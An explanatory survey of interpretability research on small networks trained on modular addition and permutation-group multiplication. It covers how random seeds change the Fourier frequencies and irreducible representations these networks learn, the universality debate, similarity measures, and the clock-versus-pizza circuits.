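# How random seeds change the frequencies and group representations that networks learn on algorithmic tasks

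## The tasks, the mathematics and the universality question

Small neural networks can learn to add whole numbers modulo a prime, or to multiply the elements of a finite group, with almost no errors. Researchers study these tasks because they can work out from the trained weights how the network arrives at its answers. When the same network is retrained with a new random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), it gives the same answers by the same kind of method, but it uses different Fourier frequencies for addition or different matrix representations for groups. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) reported this pattern across seven groups in *A Toy Model of Universality*, with the fullest count coming from fifty networks that differed only in their seed.

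### The task and the networks

In modular addition, the network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to predict the remainder when a + b is divided by p. If p = 7, for example, the answer for 5 and 4 is 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained on 30 per cent of these and tested on the rest. In the group task, the inputs are two group elements a and b, and the answer is their product ab. Addition modulo 113 is one instance of this task. Another uses the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, which gives 14,400 possible pairs. Chughtai and colleagues used 40 per cent of these for training.

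Each input is a one-hot vector, a string of zeros with a single 1 whose position marks the element. This encoding contains no information that 6 comes after 5, or that two permutations differ by only one swap, so any structure that researchers later find in the weights must have come from training.

Two network designs recur in this work. The simpler one uses lookup tables, called embeddings, to turn each input into a list of 256 numbers. The left and right inputs have separate tables because ab and ba can differ. Each of the 128 units in the hidden layer then computes a weighted sum of the two lists and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the units' outputs into a score, or logit, for every possible answer, and the highest-scoring answer is the network's output. The other design is a one-layer transformer,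 a small version of the architecture behind language models. It reads the sequence "a b =", passes information between the positions through four attention heads, and then applies a hidden layer of 512 units.

All these studies use the whole training set at every training step, so the order of the examples adds no randomness. The seed determines the starting weights and sometimes the choice of training pairs. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) drew a new training set for each run in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Chughtai and colleagues stress that the learned representations differ even when the training data are identical.

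The networks also grok, meaning that they fit the training data early but generalise to unseen pairs only much later. Power and colleagues first reported this pattern in 2022. In five runs with different seeds, Nanda and colleagues saw training accuracy climb quickly to 100 per cent while test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data. They argue that the network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually forms a general mechanism alongside the memorised answers, and finally loses those answers through weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights. They found no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. After grokking, the general mechanism is easier to study because the weights contain little else.

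### Rotations, permutations and cosets

A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element that changes nothing and, for each element, an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 7 form a group under addition, which can be pictured as the rotations of a regular heptagon, where the number *a* stands for a turn through *a*/7 of a full circle. Adding two numbers corresponds to making one turn after the other. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7 because turns of 5/7 and 4/7 make 9/7, which leaves the heptagon in the same position as a turn of 2/7.

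Adding turns still matches addition mod 7 if the number a stands for 3a/7 of a full turn instead of a/7. Dropping whole turns, 5 becomes 15/7, or 1/7, and 4 becomes 12/7, or 5/7. Together they make 6/7, the turn assigned to 2, which is 5 + 4 mod 7. The multiplier, here 3, is the frequency k. Frequency 4 produces the same turns as frequency 3 in the opposite direction, so k and p − k count as one frequency. This leaves three nonzero frequencies for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

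Order matters when combining permutations, unlike in addition. If four cards in a row read 1 2 3 4, swapping the cards in the first and third positions and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3, but reversing the row before the swap gives 2 3 4 1. Mathematicians write S4 for the group of all 24 rearrangements of four objects and S5 for the group of all 120 rearrangements of five.

Stander and colleagues use S4, the group of all 24 rearrangements of four cards, to explain cosets. Six of these rearrangements leave card 4 in last place. Doing any two of the six in succession also leaves it there, so the six form a smaller group inside S4, called a subgroup. Following each of the six with a swap of the first and last cards gives six new rearrangements, all of which put card 4 first. These make up a left coset of the subgroup. (Products are read from right to left, so the later move is the multiplication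 on the left.) If the swap comes before each of the six instead, card 1 always ends up last, and the result is a right coset. The left cosets sort the 24 rearrangements by where card 4 goes, and the right cosets sort them by which card ends up last. In both cases, the cosets have equal size and do not overlap. Knowing which coset a product lies in therefore gives one fact about the product without fully determining it.

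### Representations and characters

A representation assigns an invertible matrix to every group element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. For frequency k, the number a is assigned the rotation matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), where θ = 2πka/p. The matrices for a and b multiply to the matrix for a + b because the angles of successive rotations add.

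A representation is faithful if it assigns a different matrix to each group element. For addition modulo a prime p, every nonzero frequency gives a faithful representation, but for composite moduli some do not. In addition modulo 6, for example, frequency 2 maps both 0 and 3 to the identity matrix.

The obvious representation of S5 uses 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle the coordinates of a vector. Every shuffle leaves a vector with five equal entries unchanged, so this part can be separated from the rest. Removing it leaves a four-dimensional representation that no change of coordinates can split further. Such a representation is called irreducible, or an irrep. Every representation of a finite group breaks up into irreps, and each finite group has only finitely many of them. For addition modulo a prime p above 2, the irreps over the real numbers are one irrep for each frequency plus the trivial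 irrep, which assigns the number 1 to every element and carries no information. S5 has six non-trivial irreps.

| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Entries per matrix | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 1 | no |
| standard | 4 | 16 | yes |
| standard times sign | 4 | 16 | yes |
| first five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 25 | yes |
| second five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 25 | yes |
| six-dimensional irrep | 6 | 36 | yes |

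The sign is +1 for permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The standard irrep is the four-dimensional one just described, and multiplying its matrices by the sign gives the next irrep in the list. The third column and the trivial irrep's single entry add up to 120, the size of the group, as they must by a general theorem.

Getting from matrices back to an answer requires the character, which is the trace of a representation's matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) as a function of the group element. In a real representation of dimension d, the character never exceeds d, and it reaches d only where the matrix is the identity. Suppose c is a candidate answer to "what is ab?" The element abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab, so its character can serve as a score for c. For addition with frequency k, the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which peaks at c =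 a + b.

A faithful representation gives the correct answer a higher score than any other candidate. The sign representation ties 60 of the 120 permutations for the top score, so it can help with S5 but cannot solve it alone. In the standard irrep, the score of a candidate c is the number of places in which ab and c put the same card, minus one. The correct answer scores 4, while a candidate one swap away agrees in three places and scores 2. Because "this card is in that place" is also a statement about cosets, the same score can be described through matrices or through coset membership. Much of the later dispute about how these networks work concerns this overlap.

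### Universality, strong and weak

Researchers were asking whether separately trained networks learn the same features before they studied these tasks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly over the same images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. They concluded that the networks share a core of features, but that some rarer features form in only some of the networks. They also found groups of units that span the same small subspace in different networks, although the individual units do not match. Networks trained on group tasks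 can likewise learn the same irrep in different coordinates, so studies of these tasks compare whole irreps rather than single matrix entries.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) propose that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim they call universality. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, often a single neuron, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in several image networks. They called this evidence anecdotal but suspected that the claim was true. High correlation is limited evidence that two networks share a feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies could correlate strongly and still differ in important ways. They wanted researchers to identify the features first and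 then look for them in other networks. If universality holds in the strongest sense, they write, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and reuse it from one network to the next, but if it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one by one.

"Analogous" is a vague word, however, and Chughtai and colleagues split the universality claim into a strong and a weak form. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, networks share common principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They concluded that networks share a method but vary in their representations, which fits the weak form and contradicts the strong one. Strong universality is also easier to refute. A single pair of networks with different frequencies counts against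 it, whereas weak universality fails only if the networks have no interesting principle in common, and how much they must share is a matter of judgement.

### Why small tasks, and what can vary

Universality is hard to test in vision networks because nobody has a list of the features that one might contain. When a unit has no counterpart in a second network, the feature may be missing there, or it may be spread over several units. In group tasks the possible features are known in advance, such as the 56 frequencies for addition modulo 113 or the six non-trivial irreps of S5, so a researcher can measure how much of a trained network's weights each one accounts for. It is also practical to train many networks. Stander and colleagues trained 128 on S5, each taking about eight hours on a single graphics card. Repeated runs matter because the first S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed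 used only the sign and standard irreps, and the others appeared in further runs.

The list of possible features is complete only under a given theory of what the features are. Stander and colleagues repeated the S5 experiment with the same architecture and argued that the hidden units respond to cosets, not to matrix entries. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, including the trivial one, so their list is much longer. They also describe units tied to one type of subgroup whose weights concentrate on one five-dimensional irrep in some runs and on the other in other runs, though in their analysis the units behave identically. Counting irreps can therefore show a difference between seeds that does not appear when counting cosets.

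A new seed can change which features a network learns, how many it learns, and the order in which it learns them. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Another run might use five others, or it might use four or six. The order is visible only in snapshots taken during training. Chughtai and colleagues count irregular order as evidence against strong universality. That is fair if the claim covers the whole of training, but someone who only wants to explain the finished network could reasonably disregard the order.

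Finally, the algorithm is the sequence of steps that leads from the features to the answer. A list of features does not determine it, because two networks could contain the same frequency and use it differently. Final scores that look like characters do not determine it either, since the same score in the S5 example can be read in terms of matrices or cosets. Telling these readings apart requires removing or altering part of the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Weak universality requires some common principle at the level of the algorithm, but it does not limit which features a seed produces, how many, or in what order.

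## Addition modulo 113: one algorithm, different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one transformer trained on addition modulo 113, then looked for the same algorithm in four more networks that differed only in their random seed. They found it in all four, but no two of the five networks used the same set of frequencies.

### How the transformer adds

Choose one frequency k and let w stand for 2πk/113, so that the number a corresponds to the angle wa. The embedding replaces a by the two numbers cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb), which are the coordinates of two points on a circle. The network then needs the point that belongs to the sum of the two angles. Two identities from school trigonometry give it:

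cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

No part of the network has to work out a remainder, because whole turns do not change a sine or a cosine.

The last step scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store, so this step is a weighted sum. The network runs the procedure in parallel at several frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies, and adds the results. The logit for c is therefore a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the key frequencies k. Chughtai and colleagues later recognised this as one case of a method that works for any finite group, with characters in place of the cosines.

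The middle step is the hard one because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which a weighted sum cannot do. In the transformer, attention does some of the multiplying. At the "=" position, each attention head takes a weighted average of what it reads from a and b. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a is close to one half plus a multiple of cos(wa) − cos(wb) and a similar sine term, at a single frequency for each head. The vector that this weight multiplies also contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), so the output contains the kind of products used in the identities. Two of the four heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The weights of the other two both vary at frequency 42, but in opposite directions, so the variations cancel and the two heads together amplify all five key frequencies. The hidden layer must therefore compute the products for the remaining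 frequencies.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a smaller network, without attention, in which it is easier to see how a hidden layer can multiply. To simplify the mathematics, the paper replaces ReLU with squaring, which leaves the accuracy of its trained networks at 100 per cent. A unit that receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) and squares it produces, among other terms, twice the product of the two cosines, which contains cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). The phase φ differs from unit to unit. Each unit also produces unwanted terms that depend on its phase, but when many units share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, most of the unwanted terms cancel and the wanted one adds up. Researchers disagree about whether all modular-addition networks form the product in the same way, and the alternative circuits they have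 proposed differ mainly at this step.

### Testing the account by removing frequencies

Much of the evidence that Nanda and colleagues give for their main network is that sines and cosines of a few frequencies closely fit its weights and activations. A Fourier transform of the embedding shows six frequencies of appreciable size, and the later layers make significant use of only five. The weights from the 512 hidden units to the 113 logits lie almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five key frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the whole. For 433 of the hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's activity. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance of the logits.

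A formula can fit well and still omit something the network depends on, so they also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over pairs. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73. The main network's test loss was 0.00000024. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any of the other 51 did not raise it. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Confining the hidden layer's activity to the ten directions halved the loss. Confining it to everything outside those directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than an even guess.

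These removals show which frequencies matter. They reveal less about the middle step, since any circuit that delivers cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) to the output weights would pass the same tests. Removing any few frequencies might also hurt a network's performance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) controls for this in networks trained on addition modulo 31. It ranks the frequencies by the strength of their first-layer weights, keeps or removes the top ones, and compares the result with 20 random sets of the same size. Both networks it compares rely on a small set of input frequencies, though one spreads its dependence over more of them.

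### What other seeds and architectures learned

The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The networks trained from the other four seeds used {2, 9, 19, 31}, {40, 44, 53}, {31, 45, 49, 52} and {17, 32, 42, 51}. In each of these four networks, removing the key frequencies from the logits raised the test loss above 6, and removing everything else lowered it. All five networks had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 steps, but they formed the general mechanism at different times.

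Of the ten pairs of these networks, seven have no key frequency in common and three have exactly one. If each network had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56 available, the ten pairs would have about 2.8 shared frequencies in total on average, so the three observed are consistent with chance. Five networks are too few to rule out a mild preference for some frequencies, or to estimate well how often a network learns a particular number of them.

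Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis after changing the amount of training data, the number of layers, the prime and the form of regularisation. They conclude that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some variant of the algorithm. The table gives the number of key frequencies in each group of runs and how much of the logits' variance a weighted sum of the corresponding cosines explains.

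| Change from the main set-up | Runs | Key frequencies per run | Logit variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 90 per cent of pairs used for training | 6 | 2 to 5 | 63.9 to 99.0 |
| Two-layer transformer | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84.0 to 91.8 |
| p = 53, with stronger weight decay | 5 | 3 to 4 | 88.5 to 98.2 |
| p = 109 | 5 | 4 to 5 | 95.2 to 98.5 |
| Dropout of 20 per cent instead of weight decay | 3 | 8 to 9 | 71.3 to 74.2 |
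| Dropout of 50 per cent instead of weight decay | 3 | 5 to 7 | 86.1 to 89.4 |

Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step. Networks trained this way used more frequencies, and their embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier sense. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the training was too short and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation. The description is also a poor fit for the run with 80 per cent of the data. The cosines of that network's two key frequencies, 38 and 41, explain only 63.9 per cent of the variance, yet it answered more than 99.95 per cent of test pairs correctly, so something else must contribute to its logits. The count of key frequencies in any run also depends on the chosen threshold, because Nanda and colleagues counted a frequency when its coefficient in the output weights was not trivially small.

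Two of the five networks trained on addition modulo 109 share three frequencies (8, 32 and 41). Two sets of the same sizes drawn at random would share three or more only about once in 640 tries. Five networks make ten pairs, so the overlap is only mildly surprising, but it is a reason to train many more than five before concluding that the choice of frequencies is random.

Sparse sets of frequencies also appear outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes them in recurrent networks, which read the two numbers one after the other and carry a hidden state between them.

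### Why one frequency is not enough

In exact arithmetic, any single nonzero frequency would be enough, since only the correct answer scores 1. But some wrong answers score almost as high. With frequency 14, a candidate that misses the correct answer by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than the modulus. A candidate that misses by 16 scores 0.994. Nanda and colleagues show how adding other frequencies widens these gaps. Frequency 35 scores −0.990 at a miss of 8, which sharply lowers that candidate's total. It still scores 0.961 at a miss of 16, but frequency 52 is well below zero there and lowers the total. The waves all peak at the correct answer, while elsewhere their high and low values mostly offset each other.

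The margin is the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one. With frequency 14 alone at amplitude 1, the margin is 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. With all five key frequencies at amplitude 1, the highest wrong logit belongs to the answer that is off by 16, and the margin is 2.41. A loss as low as the main network's needs a margin of about 15. One frequency would need an amplitude of nearly 10,000 to reach that, whereas five would need a little over 6 each. Weight decay therefore favours using several frequencies.

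Addition modulo 13 has only six frequencies, so the margin can be calculated by hand. Let each frequency in use have amplitude 1. For each such frequency k, a candidate that is off by d scores 1 − cos(2πkd/13) below the correct answer, and these gaps add up. The margin is the smallest total over d = 1 to 6. Larger values of d give the same totals, because being off by 12 in one direction is the same as being off by 1 in the other.

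| Frequencies | Margin | Misses of the closest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.546 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.994 | 3 |
| 1 and 5 | 1.311 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.311 | 1 and 5 |

Adding frequency 2 to frequency 1 helps only a little, because both waves fall slowly and a candidate one step away still scores well on both. Adding frequency 5 helps more, because its wave has dropped to −0.749 one step away, where frequency 1 is still high.

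The last two rows have the same margin, although they have no frequency in common, because doubling every number modulo 13 leaves addition unchanged. Doubling only renames the numbers, and if a + b = c, then 2a + 2b = 2c. Such a renaming is a relabelling symmetry of the task. Doubling turns frequency 1 into 2 and frequency 5 into 10, which is equivalent to 3. Doubling again gives the pair 4 and 6, which has the same margin. The six frequencies therefore divide into three equally good pairs, and no other pair does better.

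For p = 113, the same argument shows that the main network's set of five frequencies has 55 other versions with exactly the same margin. The task does not favor any of these 56 sets, so something else must determine which one the network learns, and the starting weights account for much of that choice.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested directly how many frequencies are enough. Their networks concatenate two trainable embeddings and pass them through two hidden layers of 100 units. Three to five frequencies usually survive training. When they kept only one of these, the network could not do the task. With two the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. This agrees with the margin calculation, but neither result gives a fixed minimum for every architecture, and the two-frequency network trained on 80 per cent of the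 data is a reason not to state one.

### Two perfect networks with nothing linear in common

Take two idealised networks for addition modulo 13. Network A uses frequencies 1 and 5, and network B uses frequencies 2 and 3, all with amplitude 1. Since both margins are positive, both networks give the correct answer on all 169 pairs. Their logits depend only on how far a candidate is from the correct answer:

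| Miss | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 0.137 | 0.689 | 0.689 | −1.326 | 0.137 | −1.326 |
| Network B | 2 | 0.689 | −1.326 | −1.326 | 0.137 | 0.689 | 0.137 |

Both rows contain the same numbers, so the networks are equally confident as well as equally accurate. They differ in which wrong answers score highest. For 5 + 4, where the answer is 9, these are 6, 7, 11 and 12 in network A, and 1, 4, 8 and 10 in network B.

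We can find the correlation between the two sets of logits by multiplying the rows entry by entry and adding the products. Each network's logits average zero, so we don't need to correct for the mean. The correct answer contributes 2 × 2 = 4. Each miss from 1 to 6 counts twice, because a candidate can lie on either side of the correct answer, and together these contribute −4. The total is zero, so the logits are uncorrelated even though the two networks agree on every answer.

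The same result holds for any two different frequencies. The product of cos(2πkd/p) and cos(2πld/p) is half the sum of two cosines, one at frequency k − l and one at frequency k + l. A cosine whose frequency is not a multiple of p sums to zero over all values of d from 0 to p − 1. The total can therefore be nonzero only if l equals k or p − k, which count as the same frequency. Chughtai and colleagues use the general version of this fact, that the characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so the same calculation holds for networks that use different irreps of any finite group.

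The two networks' embeddings are also uncorrelated. Network A represents each number a by the cosine and sine of 2πa/13 and of 10πa/13, while network B uses the cosine and sine of 4πa/13 and of 6πa/13. Across the 13 values of a, each of these eight functions averages zero, and every function from network A is orthogonal to every function from network B.

Researchers often compare networks with linear similarity measures, which are zero for networks A and B because their coordinates are orthogonal. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of each network's coordinates so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the same inputs, then repeats the search in the remaining directions. Every correlation is zero here, because every weighted sum in network A is orthogonal to every weighted sum in network B. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) adds up the squared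 covariances between the two sets of coordinates and divides by a measure of the variation within each network. It is also zero, because all the covariances are zero. Both scores are still zero after the addition step, where each network holds the cosines and sines of a + b.

Yet network B is network A with its numbers renamed. Its embedding of a is network A's embedding of 2a, except that the direction around one of the circles is reversed. Linear measures cannot detect this match because they compare the two networks on the same input. A CCA score of zero here shows that the networks use different frequencies, but not whether they use the same algorithm, so someone who knew only the score could draw the wrong conclusion about universality.

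In trained networks the zeros are only approximate, because some pairs of networks share a frequency and barely used frequencies leave a small residue in the embedding. If we kept only the key frequencies, the main network and the seed with frequencies 31, 45, 49 and 52 would have an average CCA score of about 0.25, because two of eight directions would match perfectly and the rest not at all.

Faint noise in the unused frequencies can make CCA return a score of 1 for two networks with no key frequency in common. Nanda and colleagues used embeddings of width 128 for 113 numbers, which is wide enough for such noise to make an embedding span every possible direction over those numbers. CCA ignores the size of each direction, so any two embeddings like this would match perfectly. Discarding the faint directions first avoids the problem, and linear CKA largely avoids it because it weights directions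 by size.

### Nearly the same output, unrelated representations

Identical outputs can imply that two networks' representations are closely related. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for networks whose last step takes the dot product of a vector f(x), computed from the input x, with a stored vector g(y) for each answer y and turns the resulting logits into probabilities. If two such networks use vectors of the same length M and assign exactly the same probability to every answer on every input, then the f of one is an invertible linear transformation of the f of the other.

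The proof compares ratios of probabilities. If the two networks' probabilities all agree, so do the ratios. The logarithm of the ratio for two answers is the dot product of f(x) with the difference between their g vectors, so each pair of answers gives one linear equation that connects the two networks' f(x). M independent equations are enough to solve for one network's f in terms of the other's. This requires at least M + 1 answers whose g vectors point in sufficiently varied directions, which is called the diversity condition.

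Networks A and B meet that condition, since each has vectors of length 4 and there are 13 answers. They also have completely unrelated representations. The theorem survives because its premise fails: the two networks agree about the best answer but not about the probabilities of the others, and the disagreement over 6 and 8 as answers to 5 + 4 is enough. (The transformer itself falls outside the theorem on a technicality, because its final vectors have length 128 and it has only 113 answers.)

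The idealised networks show that nearly equal probabilities do not force nearly matching representations. If all the logits in both networks are multiplied by 10, each network gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.99999. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is then about 0.00016. If the logits are multiplied by 20 instead, it falls below a billionth. The correlation between the logits and the CCA score between the representations stay at zero throughout, since multiplying by a constant changes neither.

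*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when their representations are far from any linear match. The proof starts with a model in which each input's vector lies closest to the g vector of its most probable answer. A second model shuffles the g vectors among the answers and moves the input vectors with them, so each input keeps its answer but has different neighbours. Lengthening the g vectors then concentrates nearly all the probability on that answer, so the different neighbours barely affect the KL divergence. In a numerical example, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 units reduced the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the average CCA score never rose above 0.001.

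Networks A and B follow the same pattern, except that the numbers are renamed, whereas in the proof the answers are shuffled. A corollary shows that when every input has a single correct answer, as in modular addition, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related. Training to low loss therefore does not guarantee a common representation, and finding different frequencies in different seeds is compatible with the identifiability theorems.

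Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between models that is strong enough to guarantee similar representations when it is small. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, scaled by how much they vary, so a disagreement over two very unlikely answers still counts. If this distance is at most ε for two models with representations of length M, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε to be below 1/(2M). For networks A and B, scaling up the logits doesn't change the terms that dominate the distance, so the two networks never become close by this measure.

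A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026), uses a simpler measure, the average squared difference between the logits. It proves that a small enough difference guarantees a high average CCA score. It also proves that a small KL divergence limits this difference, provided that no answer's probability falls below a floor τ. The limit is the KL divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ, which is very large for confident networks because their τ is tiny. When the logits of networks A and B are scaled up by 10, the least likely answers have a probability of about 4 in a quadrillion. The squared difference between the logits, summed over the answers, is then 2,600, but the theorem guarantees only that it is below about 2 × 10¹⁴. Networks that have grokked modular addition are also confident, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful for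 them.

It is less certain whether ordinary training produces such pairs outside toy tasks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and restricted the final representation to two dimensions. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the average CCA score was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, so they performed similarly with different representations but did not assign nearly equal probabilities. The theorems also cover only the final vectors, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem. This gap matters less for modular-addition networks, because researchers can read the frequencies directly from the embedding instead of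 inferring them from the output.

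## Clock, pizza and approximate cosets: whether modular-addition networks share an algorithm

Networks A and B use different frequencies but combine the two inputs in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that trained networks can differ in this step too. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and described two circuits, the clock and the pizza, which start from the same circles of numbers but compute the answers differently. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. Whether the two circuits count as one algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm has to include.

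### Two ways to combine two angles

Both circuits place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/p for some frequency k. The clock is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, which adds the angles and gives candidate c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The pizza circuit averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and a − b determines their distance from the centre. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices like a pizza, and the network has to identify which slice contains the midpoint.

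Two midpoints with the same sum can lie on opposite sides of the centre. Modulo 13, for example, 5 + 4 and 11 + 11 both equal 9, but at frequency 1 their midpoints point in opposite directions. The network therefore has to treat opposite points alike, which absolute values do. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, a few absolute values are also enough to double the half-angle w(a + b)/2. The resulting score is

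|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock needs a multiplication, which attention can provide. The pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The pizza's disadvantage is the extra factor in front. At frequency 1 this factor is 0.97 for 5 + 4 but only 0.12 for 1 + 8, because 1 and 8 lie almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. The correct answer to 1 + 8 still scores highest, but its lead over the other candidates is about eight times smaller than for 5 + 4.

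### Telling the circuits apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers and proposed two measures to tell their circuits apart. Model A has constant attention, so it always gives both inputs the same weight, while Model B has ordinary attention.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a candidate answer's score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over a sample of inputs and candidates. In an ideal pizza, the score depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are identical and the measure is 1. For an ideal clock with one frequency, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B 0.33, so Model B is clearly not a pizza, but it also differs from an ideal clock.

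Distance irrelevance is calculated from the logits of correct answers alone. It is their standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. An ideal pizza scores 0. In an ideal clock, all correct logits are equal and the ratio is undefined, so a trained clock's score depends on the irregularities left by training. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

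Zhong and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing circles from the models' embeddings. With only one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4 per cent. Model B was 100 per cent accurate with three circles, and with only one its accuracy did not depend on a − b. For each isolated circle of Model A, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance of the logits, and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

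### Architecture, seeds and hybrids

Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions to see what determines which circuit a network learns. As the proportion of ordinary attention increased across networks, the circuit they learned changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed a higher proportion of ordinary attention to learn clocks. The researchers attribute this to width making the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number.

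These runs varied the architecture as well as the seed, so they do not show how often the seed alone determines which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues also found a network that met their definition of a pizza "after several tries" at width 1024 with ordinary attention, which suggests that the seed alone can make the difference. They do not report how many tries this took or what the other runs learned.

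Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They computed both measures for many networks that shared an architecture and training settings. The networks with ordinary attention covered a wide range of values, and some overlapped with the constant-attention networks. A new seed can therefore move a network some way between pizza and clock, and the networks don't divide cleanly into two kinds.

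Zhong and colleagues suggest that one network might contain both circuits, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas, but the parallel circuits they demonstrate are all pizzas. McCracken and colleagues later overstated this result by writing that the earlier work had shown both circuits in the same network. Zhong and colleagues did find a mixture over time, in a network with ordinary attention that showed a pizza-like pattern early in training before the pattern gradually faded.

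Their main comparison also leaves out most of the networks. Among the transformers that solved the task, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones had embeddings that counted as circular. Some of the other embeddings formed lines or looping curves when plotted, which Zhong and colleagues took as signs of further algorithms. McCracken and colleagues reproduced such curves and found that they appear when a plot pairs directions from two different frequencies. This explains the strange plots but not all of the exclusions, because the circularity test checks each direction separately, regardless of how a plot pairs them.

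### How the neurons of one frequency cooperate

Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on comparing outputs with formulas to establish what the hidden layer of a pizza network computes. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the layer's units together produce that result. Their networks have constant attention and 512 hidden units, and they add modulo 59.

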